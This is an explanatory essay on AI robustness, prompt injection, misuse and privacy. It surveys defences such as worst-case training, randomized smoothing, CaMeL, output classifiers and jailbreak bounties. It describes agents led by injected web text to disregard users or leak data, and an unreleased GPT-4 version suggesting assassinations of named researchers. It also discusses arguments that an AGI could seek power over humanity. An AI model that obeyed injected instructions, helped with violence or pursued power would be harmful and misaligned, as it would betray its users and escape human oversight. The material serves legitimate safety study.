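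Christiano's definition is too loose to settle whether an agent that takes a green screen to mean "supplied" has the wrong goal or has only misunderstood a word, so the question may have no definite answer. Shah and colleagues would call the case misalignment because it results from the agent's training. Critics of the alignment frame can therefore cite the faulty power line and the miscounted mugs as problems that alignment leaves out, but not every failure under distribution shift.

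### Training and certifying against the worst case

For hostile inputs, researchers can build the opponent into the training. Ordinary training aims for a small average error. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced that aim with a worst-case one:

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ ~ D [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label. D is the distribution that such pairs come from, and E means the average over it. The model's weights are θ, and the loss L increases as the model's answer gets worse. The opponent may add any change δ from the allowed set S, for example one that alters every pixel by a tiny amount. The "max", which ordinary training leaves out, finds the allowed change that raises the loss most for each input, and the outer part of the formula finds weights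 that keep the average of these worst losses low.

The researchers could not compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so they approximated it. Their program starts from a random allowed change, adjusts it step by step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls it back whenever it leaves S. The model then trains on the altered image with the correct label. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best network for handwritten digits was right more than 89% of the time, but a network for small colour photographs was right only 46% of the time. Both had to be considerably larger than a network for unaltered images alone.

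If the loss is low for every change in S, no allowed change can make the model fail. In practice, developers know only that their own search found no change with a higher loss, and stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. Developers also choose S, and a set limited to small pixel changes gives no protection against a photograph taken from an odd angle. The method doesn't check whether L measures what people want. If L doesn't, worst-case training will produce a model that reliably does the wrong thing.

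Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, offered a proof in place of a search. Their method works on top of any image classifier:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel of each. The noise follows a bell curve whose width is σ.
2. Have the classifier label all the noisy copies, and return the most common label as the answer.
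3. From the votes, estimate pA, a lower bound on the probability of the winning label, and pB, an upper bound on the probability of any other label.
4. Calculate the radius within which the answer cannot change:

radius = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because 90% of the area under the curve lies below 1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. The radius measures the total size of a change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel, where black is 0 and white is 1. A change of 0.64 could alter 100 pixel values by about 16 brightness levels each, out of 255.

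The proof works because altering the image shifts every noisy copy by the same amount, and the old and new clouds of copies overlap. A small shift can therefore change only a limited share of the votes. With two possible labels, the original winner's share after a change of size d is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ converts back to a probability. In the example, this lower bound falls to one half when d reaches 0.64.

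Certifying an image takes a lot of computation. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds for each image. Noise also lowers accuracy. At σ = 0.25, the classifier labelled 67% of images correctly, and 49% were both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5. Raising σ to 1.0 extended certificates to a radius of 3, but only for 12% of images, and overall accuracy fell to 44%.

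The method guarantees, with at most a 0.1% chance of error in these experiments, that the label will stay the same within the radius, but not that the label is right. Cohen and colleagues proved that no formula using the vote probabilities alone could guarantee a larger radius. The approach also depends on a sensible measure of how big a change is. Such a measure exists for pixels but not for text, where inserting the word "not" is a tiny edit that can reverse an instruction. An agent that reads web pages has to handle any text a stranger might write.

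### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in the material a system reads that gets the system to follow an outsider's instructions. In an example from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), a user asks an agent to find a suitable apartment, and one of the listings contains text that leads the agent to recommend it regardless of the user's criteria. An agent with access to email could do much more damage, such as sending a stranger the user's bank statements. OpenAI compares the technique to the phishing emails that trick people. (It also breaks the norms on where information should go, so it is partly a privacy problem.)

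The agent in such a case is still trying to do what its user wants. Like the assistant who bought apples, it has the right aim but a false belief, this time about whose wishes it is reading. If it recognised that the text came from a stranger and obeyed anyway, it would no longer be trying to serve its user, but current models can't reliably recognise this.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by telling the database in advance which part is the command, so that nothing in the rest can ever run. A language model has no such division, because it receives a single sequence of text and predicts what comes next. David C, a technical director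 at the NCSC, therefore thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be "totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be". Developers can mark untrusted text or train a model to favour its instructions, but the underlying technology still doesn't separate instructions from other text.

The NCSC post calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that a less privileged party can trick it into using its powers. The post therefore advises using ordinary code to limit what the system can do, and giving a model that is reading a stranger's message no more privileges than the stranger has. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the post advises that it may be better not to use a language model for the job.

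OpenAI came to a similar view that month. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes the company as saying that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company tests Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train an AI attacker, which tries attacks in simulation and has found strategies that human testers missed. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that such testing catches obvious failures without changing the underlying situation. Eriksen wanted clearer limits on what these systems may do and whose instructions they should follow.

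By March 2026 OpenAI was putting more weight on limiting the damage a manipulated system can do. According to its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective attacks now resemble the manipulation of people, so filtering them out is difficult in the same way as detecting lies. The company compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Employers expect some customers to lie to these workers, so they cap refunds as well as training staff. Similarly, ChatGPT checks whether a web request would send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the request.

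Training still prevents many attacks. OpenAI reports that most known attacks on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and it has found that training on beneficial traits increases resistance to hostile prompts. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, concludes that training models to rank trusted instructions above other text reduces the risk of prompt injection without eliminating it. Because some attacks can still succeed, alignment training doesn't justify giving an agent powers that would be disastrous in a stranger's hands.

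### Keeping instructions and data apart

If a model cannot separate instructions from data, the software around it can. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A "privileged" language model receives the user's request and writes a complete plan as a short computer program. It never sees emails, web pages or any other untrusted material.
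2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the calls to tools such as email.
3. When the plan needs something from an untrusted text, a second, "quarantined" model reads the text and returns a value, such as an address. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each call to a tool, a policy written in code inspects the labels and allows or refuses the call.

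Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a group chat and send him a meeting time. A hostile message in the chat can't add a step that forwards the user's files, because the plan was complete before any model read the chat. But the message might still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address. A policy against sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources would prevent that, but it would also stop the agent from doing what the user asked.

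The design guarantees control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted text cannot add actions to the plan. The guarantee holds even if the text can fool both models, so it does not rely on alignment. However, an agent gets less done when it must plan without seeing the untrusted text. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on industrial tasks that several agents complete together. Applying CaMeL to each agent cut the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models.

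Blind planning is even harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the plan must allow for every pop-up and failed click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write branches for such events in advance. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 for simpler office tasks, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading unprotected models. The paper also describes a weakness called branch steering, in which a misleading page can make the quarantined model misreport what is on the screen and so send the agent down a branch already in the plan. Policies do little to prevent this, because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check.

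The guarantee also does not extend to groups of protected agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several CaMeL agents and found that untrusted text that one agent had handled correctly could become part of the next agent's instructions. They proved that, under mild assumptions, any such group with at least one untrusted source has this flaw. This result closely parallels Großmann's claim that alignment does not compose.

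The fix gave agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter kept anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. In tests on office, banking and travel tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. On the industrial tasks, the fix lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average. One model, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack without these protections, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading that as immunity, since attackers who adapt to their target have beaten every leading model in large-scale tests.

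The interpreter must also be correct. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports holes in CaMeL's defences and builds a similar system on an interpreter with a formal proof of correctness. It also finds that some kinds of task are impossible unless the defences are weakened. The basic difficulty is that people often want an agent to act on what it reads, as when they ask it to deal with whatever is in the inbox. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, describe a general trade-off in which each increase in an agent's flexibility gives attackers more ways to attack it. For general-purpose agents, *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) recommends the more modest aim of making easy attacks unlikely to succeed and hard ones resource-intensive.

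### Checking actions and releasing in stages

Checking an agent's actions before they run is less restrictive, because the agent can still read anything. *PlanGuard* (2026) uses a separate planner that sees only the user's request and lists the expected actions. The system compares each action the agent proposes with that list and examines the intent of any that don't match. No attack succeeded in its tests on one standard benchmark. This result is evidence about the attacks in the benchmark, not a proof like the one behind control-flow integrity.

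Nikolaou and colleagues check a whole CaMeL plan before its first step. Their program converts the plan into a map of every path it could take and tests each path against rules such as "never isolate a computer from the network without approval". If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of the violation and tries again. This catches a forbidden step before the agent has spent time and money on the earlier ones. The check covers only the rules someone thought to write, and because the map simplifies loops, it may also block some safe plans.

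A person can do the checking instead. ChatGPT's agent pauses for approval before it completes a purchase, and on sensitive sites it stops if the user switches to another tab. This protects users only to the extent that they read what they approve, and an agent that asks for approval of every action saves them little time.

None of these checks would have helped with the faulty power line, because sending current down it was a normal action that any rule would have allowed. Staged deployment is better suited to problems that nobody has foreseen. The developer releases a system to a few users or for low-stakes work, watches for failures, and expands its use only if the results are good. A system that fails 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent uses without a failure, so 300 clean uses are fairly strong evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Equally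 strong evidence that the rate is below 0.1%, roughly what the 100-step agent needed at each step, takes about 3,000 clean uses.

A trial causes delay and puts the first users at risk. Its results also apply only to similar conditions, so a pilot in spring provides little evidence of how a system will perform in a heatwave. It provides even less evidence about attacks, because attackers have much more reason to study a system that manages millions of inboxes than one that a few hundred people use for minor errands. David C therefore recommends logging what a system does throughout its life, including its failed tool calls, since an attacker will usually need several attempts to succeed.

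## Misuse: when a system serves a harmful user

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or defrauding pensioners. The user is the one who wants the harm, unlike when someone plants hidden instructions in a web page to work against the user. The system may work perfectly throughout. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that misuse requires no divergence from the user's intention. Following instructions correctly therefore cannot prevent harm when the instructions are harmful.

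### Whose intent counts

As in the weapon case, a model aligned to its user will help an attacker, while one aligned to its developer may refuse. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment as acting as the developer intended, so on its definition a better-aligned model is more likely to refuse harmful requests. But the paper also describes alignment training that worked in the attacker's favour. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible to users, and only afterwards to avoid harm. When a tester of the intermediate version posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. That version, which OpenAI never intended to release, was in one sense better aligned with its user than the final product.

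The harm an obedient model adds depends on what the user could have done without it. Großmann imagines a small group of hackers who can break into familiar systems but would normally give up on a target that runs unfamiliar software. An aligned model explains how the software is organised and helps them interpret its logs. A new employee might ask for the same help, and no single answer breaks a rule, but together the answers may make the break-in possible.

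### When the developer or the state is the misuser

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind define misuse as a user causing harm "against the intent of the developer". That is sensible for a company planning how to protect its own products, but it leaves out harm that the developer wants. If a company deliberately built a system to hurt people, the harm would not count as misalignment either, because they also define that by the developer's intent, and it would not be a mistake or a structural risk. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem". If the principal wants to do harm, better alignment makes things worse. Their remedies mostly lie outside the model, and include punishing misuse under criminal law and denying malicious actors the large computing clusters needed to develop powerful systems.

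Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that something like this is already happening. The methods that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a historical event or a political opinion. Ball and Hackemann find examples at every stage of a model's development:

- **Pretraining.** Chinese companies remove text that matches lists of politically sensitive keywords. The effects reach other countries' models, some of which censor themselves when prompted in Simplified Chinese because so much of the available text already reflects the government's influence.
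- **Post-training.** China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.
- **Deployment.** Journalists from the Financial Times watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal, presumably because a filter had reacted to it. In the United States, Elon Musk announced plans to "fix" answers from the chatbot Grok, and its tone soon changed, apparently through edits to its standing instructions. One edit, which told Grok to be more "politically incorrect", also led it to praise Hitler.

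A chatbot that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre is doing what its developer and the Chinese government want, so it would pass a test of whether it behaves as its developer intended.

Ball and Hackemann accept that societies disagree about where free speech ends, so they reserve the word "misuse" for control that violates internationally recognised human rights or that serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. The human rights test clearly covers the Tiananmen case. The second test is looser, and might well cover a company whose chatbot quietly favoured the company's own products.

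Ball and Hackemann also consider the view that the danger is exaggerated. Governments can censor without alignment methods, as China does by banning foreign models. In democracies, courts and laws such as the EU's AI Act restrict manipulation. They reply that such protection depends on the rule of law and on a state's ability to check what foreign models do, and that many countries have no comparable law. Others might conclude that alignment research should stop, since nobody expects Microsoft to inspect what people write in Word. Ball and Hackemann reject this because criminals would find unprotected models much more useful. They instead favor a variety of competing models and standard tests for censorship that outsiders can run without a developer's cooperation.

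Several of the tools they criticise, including data filters and output filters, are not alignment methods in the narrow sense. The owner of an output filter decides what it blocks, so their argument applies just as much to the safeguards that critics of the alignment frame recommend.

### The alignment dilemma

If aligned systems are dangerous in the wrong hands and misaligned systems are dangerous in anyone's, success at alignment may only exchange one danger for another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine this worry for AGI, by which they mean AI superior to humans in virtually every cognitive capacity. That is a much higher bar than Google DeepMind's. The argument runs as follows:

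1. A misaligned AGI would have goals that its designers did not intend.
2. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so it would have a reason to seek them.
3. It would be able to overpower humanity, so there is a high risk that it would.
4. An aligned AGI would pursue the goals of the people it was aligned with.
5. It would be equally powerful, so those people could use it to dominate everyone else.
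6. Plausibly, nobody can be trusted with that much power, and if many people had access, any one of them might try.

Misuse on this scale seems to require alignment, because nobody can carry out a long plan with a system that pursues its own aims.

One main objection to the premise that an AGI would seek power is that moderate power is usually enough, and that trying to overpower humanity has costs as well as benefits. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the costs would be small for a system so superior to us. They also expect developers to build systems with open-ended goals, such as "maximise pleasure" rather than "have fun tonight", and more power always helps with a goal that has no limit. Even if an AGI had a more direct way to pursue its goal, it could use that and seek power too, just as people who know that water matters most for survival still look after their health in other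 ways.

The other objection is that an AGI might not pursue a single goal. Training may instead produce a bundle of habits that different situations trigger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that planning is so useful that any system worth calling an AGI would be able to do it, and that the habits training selected for their usefulness could include grabbing power. They add that if superintelligent aliens were on their way to Earth, we would have good reason to worry even if every theory about their intentions had failed. This is a persuasive case for caution, but it doesn't estimate how likely a takeover is.

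Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more critical of the argument that alignment leads to misuse. The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that this follows from the definition of alignment, since a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want. They point out that it depends on whom the system is aligned with. If it served everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody would be left outside the group for it to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to carry out a tyrant's plans. It might also share its controllers' present goals but not adopt their later ones, which would make long schemes harder. And some misaligned systems, such as those with modest, closed-ended goals, might pose little risk of takeover.

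Because of these possibilities, they call the relationship a tradeoff and don't claim to have proved that it always holds. Alignment doesn't by definition make misuse inevitable, so whether alignment work increases misuse depends on the particular methods and has to be tested empirically.

They conclude that several current methods plausibly increase this risk. Training on human ratings or written principles makes a model more helpful and honest, and therefore more useful to someone with bad aims. Harmlessness training counters this, but a malicious developer can omit or reverse it. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" (2022), which describes a way to train models on written principles, acknowledges that the method makes "pernicious systems" easier to train. Representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations, gives fine control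 to anyone with access to those activations. Making a system easy to correct also makes it easy for someone with bad aims to redirect.

Robustness research looks better to them because it makes behaviour more stable without giving anyone a new way to steer it. They also favour methods that limit what an untrusted system can do. Many social measures, including outside risk assessments, clear liability and less intense competition between developers, should reduce both dangers. They call their conclusions speculative and cover only a few techniques.

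The comparison behind the tradeoff is a little unfair to alignment. An AI that nobody can direct is hard to misuse because it is hard to use for anything, and few developers would want to sell one. But the argument is right that better control over a model won't by itself reduce misuse. Somebody also has to decide who gets that control and what they may use it for.

### When harmful and legitimate requests are identical

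Developers usually handle misuse by training the model to recognise and refuse harmful requests. This works when a request makes its purpose clear, but many don't. A company's security team and a criminal may both ask how a piece of malware works. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that refusing by topic is not enough in cybersecurity, because the same help supports both attackers and defenders. It proposes judging requests on several dimensions that affect which side gains more.

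A model's judgment of such requests can vary from one run to the next. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), the same model gave different answers to the same question about discreet intelligence-gathering software. In one run it refused, reasoning that the conversation showed malicious intent. In another it gave technical details and remarked that they had both good and bad uses. More consistent training could remove this variation, but it could not determine which answer was right, because that depended on who was asking.

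The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of the model. For example, a bank and a thief could send the bank's customers identical polite emails asking them to confirm their details. The thief's email is dangerous because of the address it comes from and what happens to the replies, and the model that wrote it may have access to neither.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to test whether advice can be chosen so well that it helps only honest users. In its model, whatever a defender gains an attacker loses, and vice versa. Suppose a guard can watch one of two paintings, worth $3 million and $1 million, and a thief can try to steal one. The guard does best by choosing at random, watching the expensive painting three-quarters of the time. The thief can then expect $750,000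 from trying for either painting. The thief does best by trying for the expensive one only a quarter of the time.

With two paintings, both sides can work this out for themselves. With thousands of options, the hard part is finding out which are worth using at all. Mattsson and colleagues prove that the defender's best strategy reveals this, so anyone who has it can find the attacker's best strategy by solving a set of linear equations. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that this is an easier type of problem than finding either strategy from scratch. It follows that an AI giving advice cannot satisfy all of these conditions:

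- It always gives the defender enough information to find the best defence.
- In at least one game, the attacker still can't find the best attack.
- It does not know who is asking, so its advice is equally available to both.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve linear equations and any problem the defender can solve. It applies only to games of pure conflict, and to almost all of those. Most requests to a chatbot are not part of such a game, so the theorem does not establish how often helpfulness and safety conflict in practice.

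An AI can do more to help defenders if it doesn't have to be completely helpful. Mattsson and colleagues construct a game with four equally likely situations. In two of them, knowing the situation lets the defender win, and in the other two it lets the attacker win. If the AI always announces the situation, the defender wins half the time, no more than without advice. If the AI announces it only when the information favours the defender, the defender wins three-quarters of the time. Software companies face a similar choice when they decide how much to publish about a security flaw.

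The other option is to learn something about the user. An AI could ask follow-up questions that, for example, a real victim of bullying could answer more easily than a bully. But attackers can lie, and they will make the effort if the advice is valuable enough. A user's history or identity is more reliable evidence, but using it means honest users lose some privacy.

### The limits of filtering

Many developers add filters that check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such filters cannot always work. For any sufficiently varied set of innocent requests, there is a possible model and a set of harmful requests to it that no filter running much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist.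 These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but take a fixed amount of computing to solve. Roughly, the model runs long enough to finish a calculation that the filter cannot.

They also show that any model has a counterpart of similar speed whose answers are harmful by some standard, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's answers. This holds even for a filter that runs longer than the model, though it again relies on time-lock puzzles. Answers can also be hard to judge in practice. For example, a long business plan might save money by subtly excluding certain customers.

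Both results show that such models can exist, but not that any of today's models are among them. Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but argue that flaws that once seemed contrived have led to real thefts, including one of more than $60 million from users of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network in 2016. They conclude that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, so outside filters cannot replace a well-behaved model.

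That favours alignment, because some of the protection then has to come from inside the model. But the result from Mattsson and colleagues applies even to an AI with perfect judgment, if it lacks information about whom it is advising. Preventing misuse therefore takes both a model disposed to refuse harmful requests and information that the model doesn't have.

Harmful requests are also rare, so even an accurate detector can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose that 100 out of 10 million requests are harmful, and that a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will catch 95 harmful requests and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the flagged requests will be harmful. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless requests.

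Looking at accounts as well as single requests helps a great deal when the detector's errors are independent. Suppose they are, and that one account in 100,000 sends only harmful requests while the rest send none. If the detector flags an account's first two requests, the chance that the account is harmful rises to about 90%. But real errors are not independent, because a toxicologist whose first question looks suspicious will probably ask a second one that looks just as bad. Shah and colleagues suggest restricting users who often trigger the monitors. Without human review, this would fall hardest on people like the toxicologist.

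### Classifiers in practice

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the filters that developers have described in most detail. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) started with a written list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model wrote many examples of each kind, and the researchers used these to train two smaller models. One checks requests, and the other reads the answer as the main model produces it and can stop it partway through. Changing what the classifiers block requires revising the list and retraining them.

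The researchers invited 405 people to try to defeat an early version of the system, offering rewards of up to $15,000. The goal was a universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably gets past the safeguards across a whole subject. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, though some extracted harmful information. This version also refused far too many harmless requests. An improved version, which the researchers tested automatically, refused more than 95% of attempted jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. These figures therefore describe a different version from the one people tried to defeat.

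Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the system need much less computation. Their classifiers judge each answer together with the request that prompted it, since an answer can look harmless on its own. Checking everything this carefully would be slow and compute-intensive, so a very light test, a linear probe, goes first. It calculates a weighted sum of the main model's internal activations, which are numbers the model has already computed to write its answer. About 5.5% of traffic looks suspicious enough to go on to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

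The table compares four versions. Compute use is relative to Anthropic's earlier system. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the test questions.

| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer judged together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
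| Two stages, without the probe | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system with the probe | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the saving in compute. If the earlier system added roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues reported, the new one adds less than 1%. The evidence for better protection is thinner. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against the final system. At the earlier system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also compare their refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, although their own table lists a rate of only 0.073% for the earlier system.

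At a refusal rate of 0.05%, 10 million requests would produce 5,000 refusals, most of them presumably mistaken if harmful requests are as rare as in the example above. That seems acceptable for these classifiers, which are meant to make it harder to build weapons capable of killing many people. It would be harder to justify for fraud or ordinary hacking, where legitimate and harmful requests overlap much more. The system also differs from the outside filters in the impossibility proofs because its probe uses the model's internal calculations. Those proofs therefore don't rule it out, though that doesn't guarantee that it works.

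### Limiting who can use what

Shah and colleagues describe testing a model first for abilities that could cause serious harm, and adding these safeguards only if it has them. A separate team then tries to defeat the safeguards. Because real attackers may put in much more effort, the team gets advantages such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work.

For the most dangerous abilities, developers can give access only to vetted users. Vetting helps distinguish between users who send identical requests. Once a hospital's security team has verified its identity, the model can help find flaws in the hospital's network without inferring the team's motives from the wording of its request. AI companies already do this to some extent by offering their most advanced models only to approved organisations, at least at first. But a small charity or an independent researcher may find it hard to qualify,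 while powerful institutions qualify easily. Vetting therefore reduces misuse by strangers but can add to the concentration of power that worries Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung.

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it. Ball and Hackemann describe the two usual methods. Filtering by a list of keywords or blocked websites takes little compute and removes specific facts, while a trained classifier can also find more abstract material. The developer must choose the filter before training begins, and correcting a bad choice may mean training the model again from the start. The removed material may also be useful for medicine or defence, and a capable model could work out some of it from the remaining data.

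This approach matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The developer of such a model cannot monitor its users or force them to keep a filter running, and further training can undo its habit of refusing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering the pretraining data gives open-weight models safeguards that resist this kind of tampering. (Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, which Shah and colleagues say has so far proved elusive.)

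Models that stay on a company's own computers need protection against theft. Whoever steals the weights has the same control over the model as its designers, so training it to obey its developer doesn't help. Shah and colleagues recommend limiting the number of people who can access the weights without anyone else's approval. Staff would instead train and test the model through secure interfaces that prevent them from copying it. These restrictions also give some protection against a malicious employee, but not against a company whose leaders want to misuse the model.

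None of these measures will stop every attacker, so it also makes sense to protect their targets. Shah and colleagues propose using AI to find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure before others can exploit them. Unlike a model's refusal, repairing a flaw in a hospital's systems protects it no matter which model the attacker uses or who controls that model.

### Anthropic's training delay

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Associated Press). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

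*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay in which Amodei announced the delay, treats misuse and loss of control as separate problems. Whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how well the developer tests them. Loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well anyone can see what it is doing, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. On this view, spending more time on alignment does not by itself determine whether a criminal could use the model.

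A company could misuse its own model, and neither better safeguards against users nor a delay in training would stop it. In his essay, Amodei calls for laws that would place independent evaluators inside AI companies, and Ortutay reports that they would have "employee-like access" to assess safety practices. These evaluators might notice if a company were turning a model against the public, which filters controlled by the company can't be relied on to prevent.

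## Privacy: when information goes where it should not

Misuse requires someone who wants to do harm. Privacy can fail when nobody does, as when a user asks a chatbot for a sample discharge letter and gets a real patient's. People use the word "privacy" for at least three different problems with AI:

- **Memorisation:** a model stores personal or confidential text from its training data and reproduces it.
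- **Inference:** a model works out a fact about someone from traces that look harmless, such as years of forum posts under a pseudonym.
- **Misplaced disclosure:** an agent passes on information that it received for another purpose, for example by mentioning a user's illness to an employer.

These problems need different remedies. Removing a medical record from the training data will not stop an agent from forwarding the same record when the agent finds it in an inbox.

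The person harmed is often not one of the system's principals. The patient may never have used the chatbot, and the forum user did not use the agent that identified them.

### Text that models store

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) distinguish memorisation from extraction in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. A model has memorised a text if someone could reconstruct the text by examining the model in any way. Extraction, which means getting the model to write the text out, is the usual evidence of memorisation, because a model that reproduces a long and distinctive passage must have stored it.

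The standard test works in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Researchers take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50, and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Cooper and colleagues calculated the probability of this instead of trying it once:

p = P(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

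A product of 50 probabilities is usually very small. Even if the model gave every correct token a 90% chance, p would be only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or about one word-for-word reproduction per 1,000 attempts. To measure a whole book, they moved the 100-token window forward ten characters at a time, producing roughly 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculated how much of the book lay inside at least one extracted stretch.

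The researchers also ran the test on a novel published after the model was trained, which the model could not have memorised. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold, so false alarms are unlikely.

Cooper and colleagues applied the method to 14 open-weight models and 200 books, half of them chosen at random. Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books, with some striking exceptions. The table shows how much of two novels lay in passages with p of at least 1%.

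| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

A low average rate of memorisation can hide the fact that a model has memorised almost all of a particular book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from a collection of nearly 200,000 books that includes *Harry Potter*. But when researchers gave it the opening words of *Harry Potter*, it wrote out a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. In January 2026 researchers reported that commercial models can also reproduce long passages from books.

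A famous novel is much easier to memorise than a patient's letter, since people quote it all over the web and a model may meet the same sentences many times. A letter that appears once is probably safer. Still, a low average tells a particular patient very little about whether the model has stored their letter. The test also misses some of what a model has stored, because longer prompts brought out passages that 50 tokens did not. (The same results matter for copyright, which raises separate questions about who may use a text for training.)

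A faithful model might still reproduce the letter. Its developer can train it to refuse requests for people's records, but this helps only when the model detects that it is about to reproduce a record, which it did not do in the discharge-letter case. Training a model to refuse also leaves the text in its weights, where anyone who downloads an open-weight model can look for it.

### Working out who someone is

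A study by Latanya Sweeney found that postcode, date of birth and gender alone were enough to single out 87% of people in the United States. Pseudonymous forum accounts still stayed fairly safe, because matching their posts to a real person took a skilled investigator hours.

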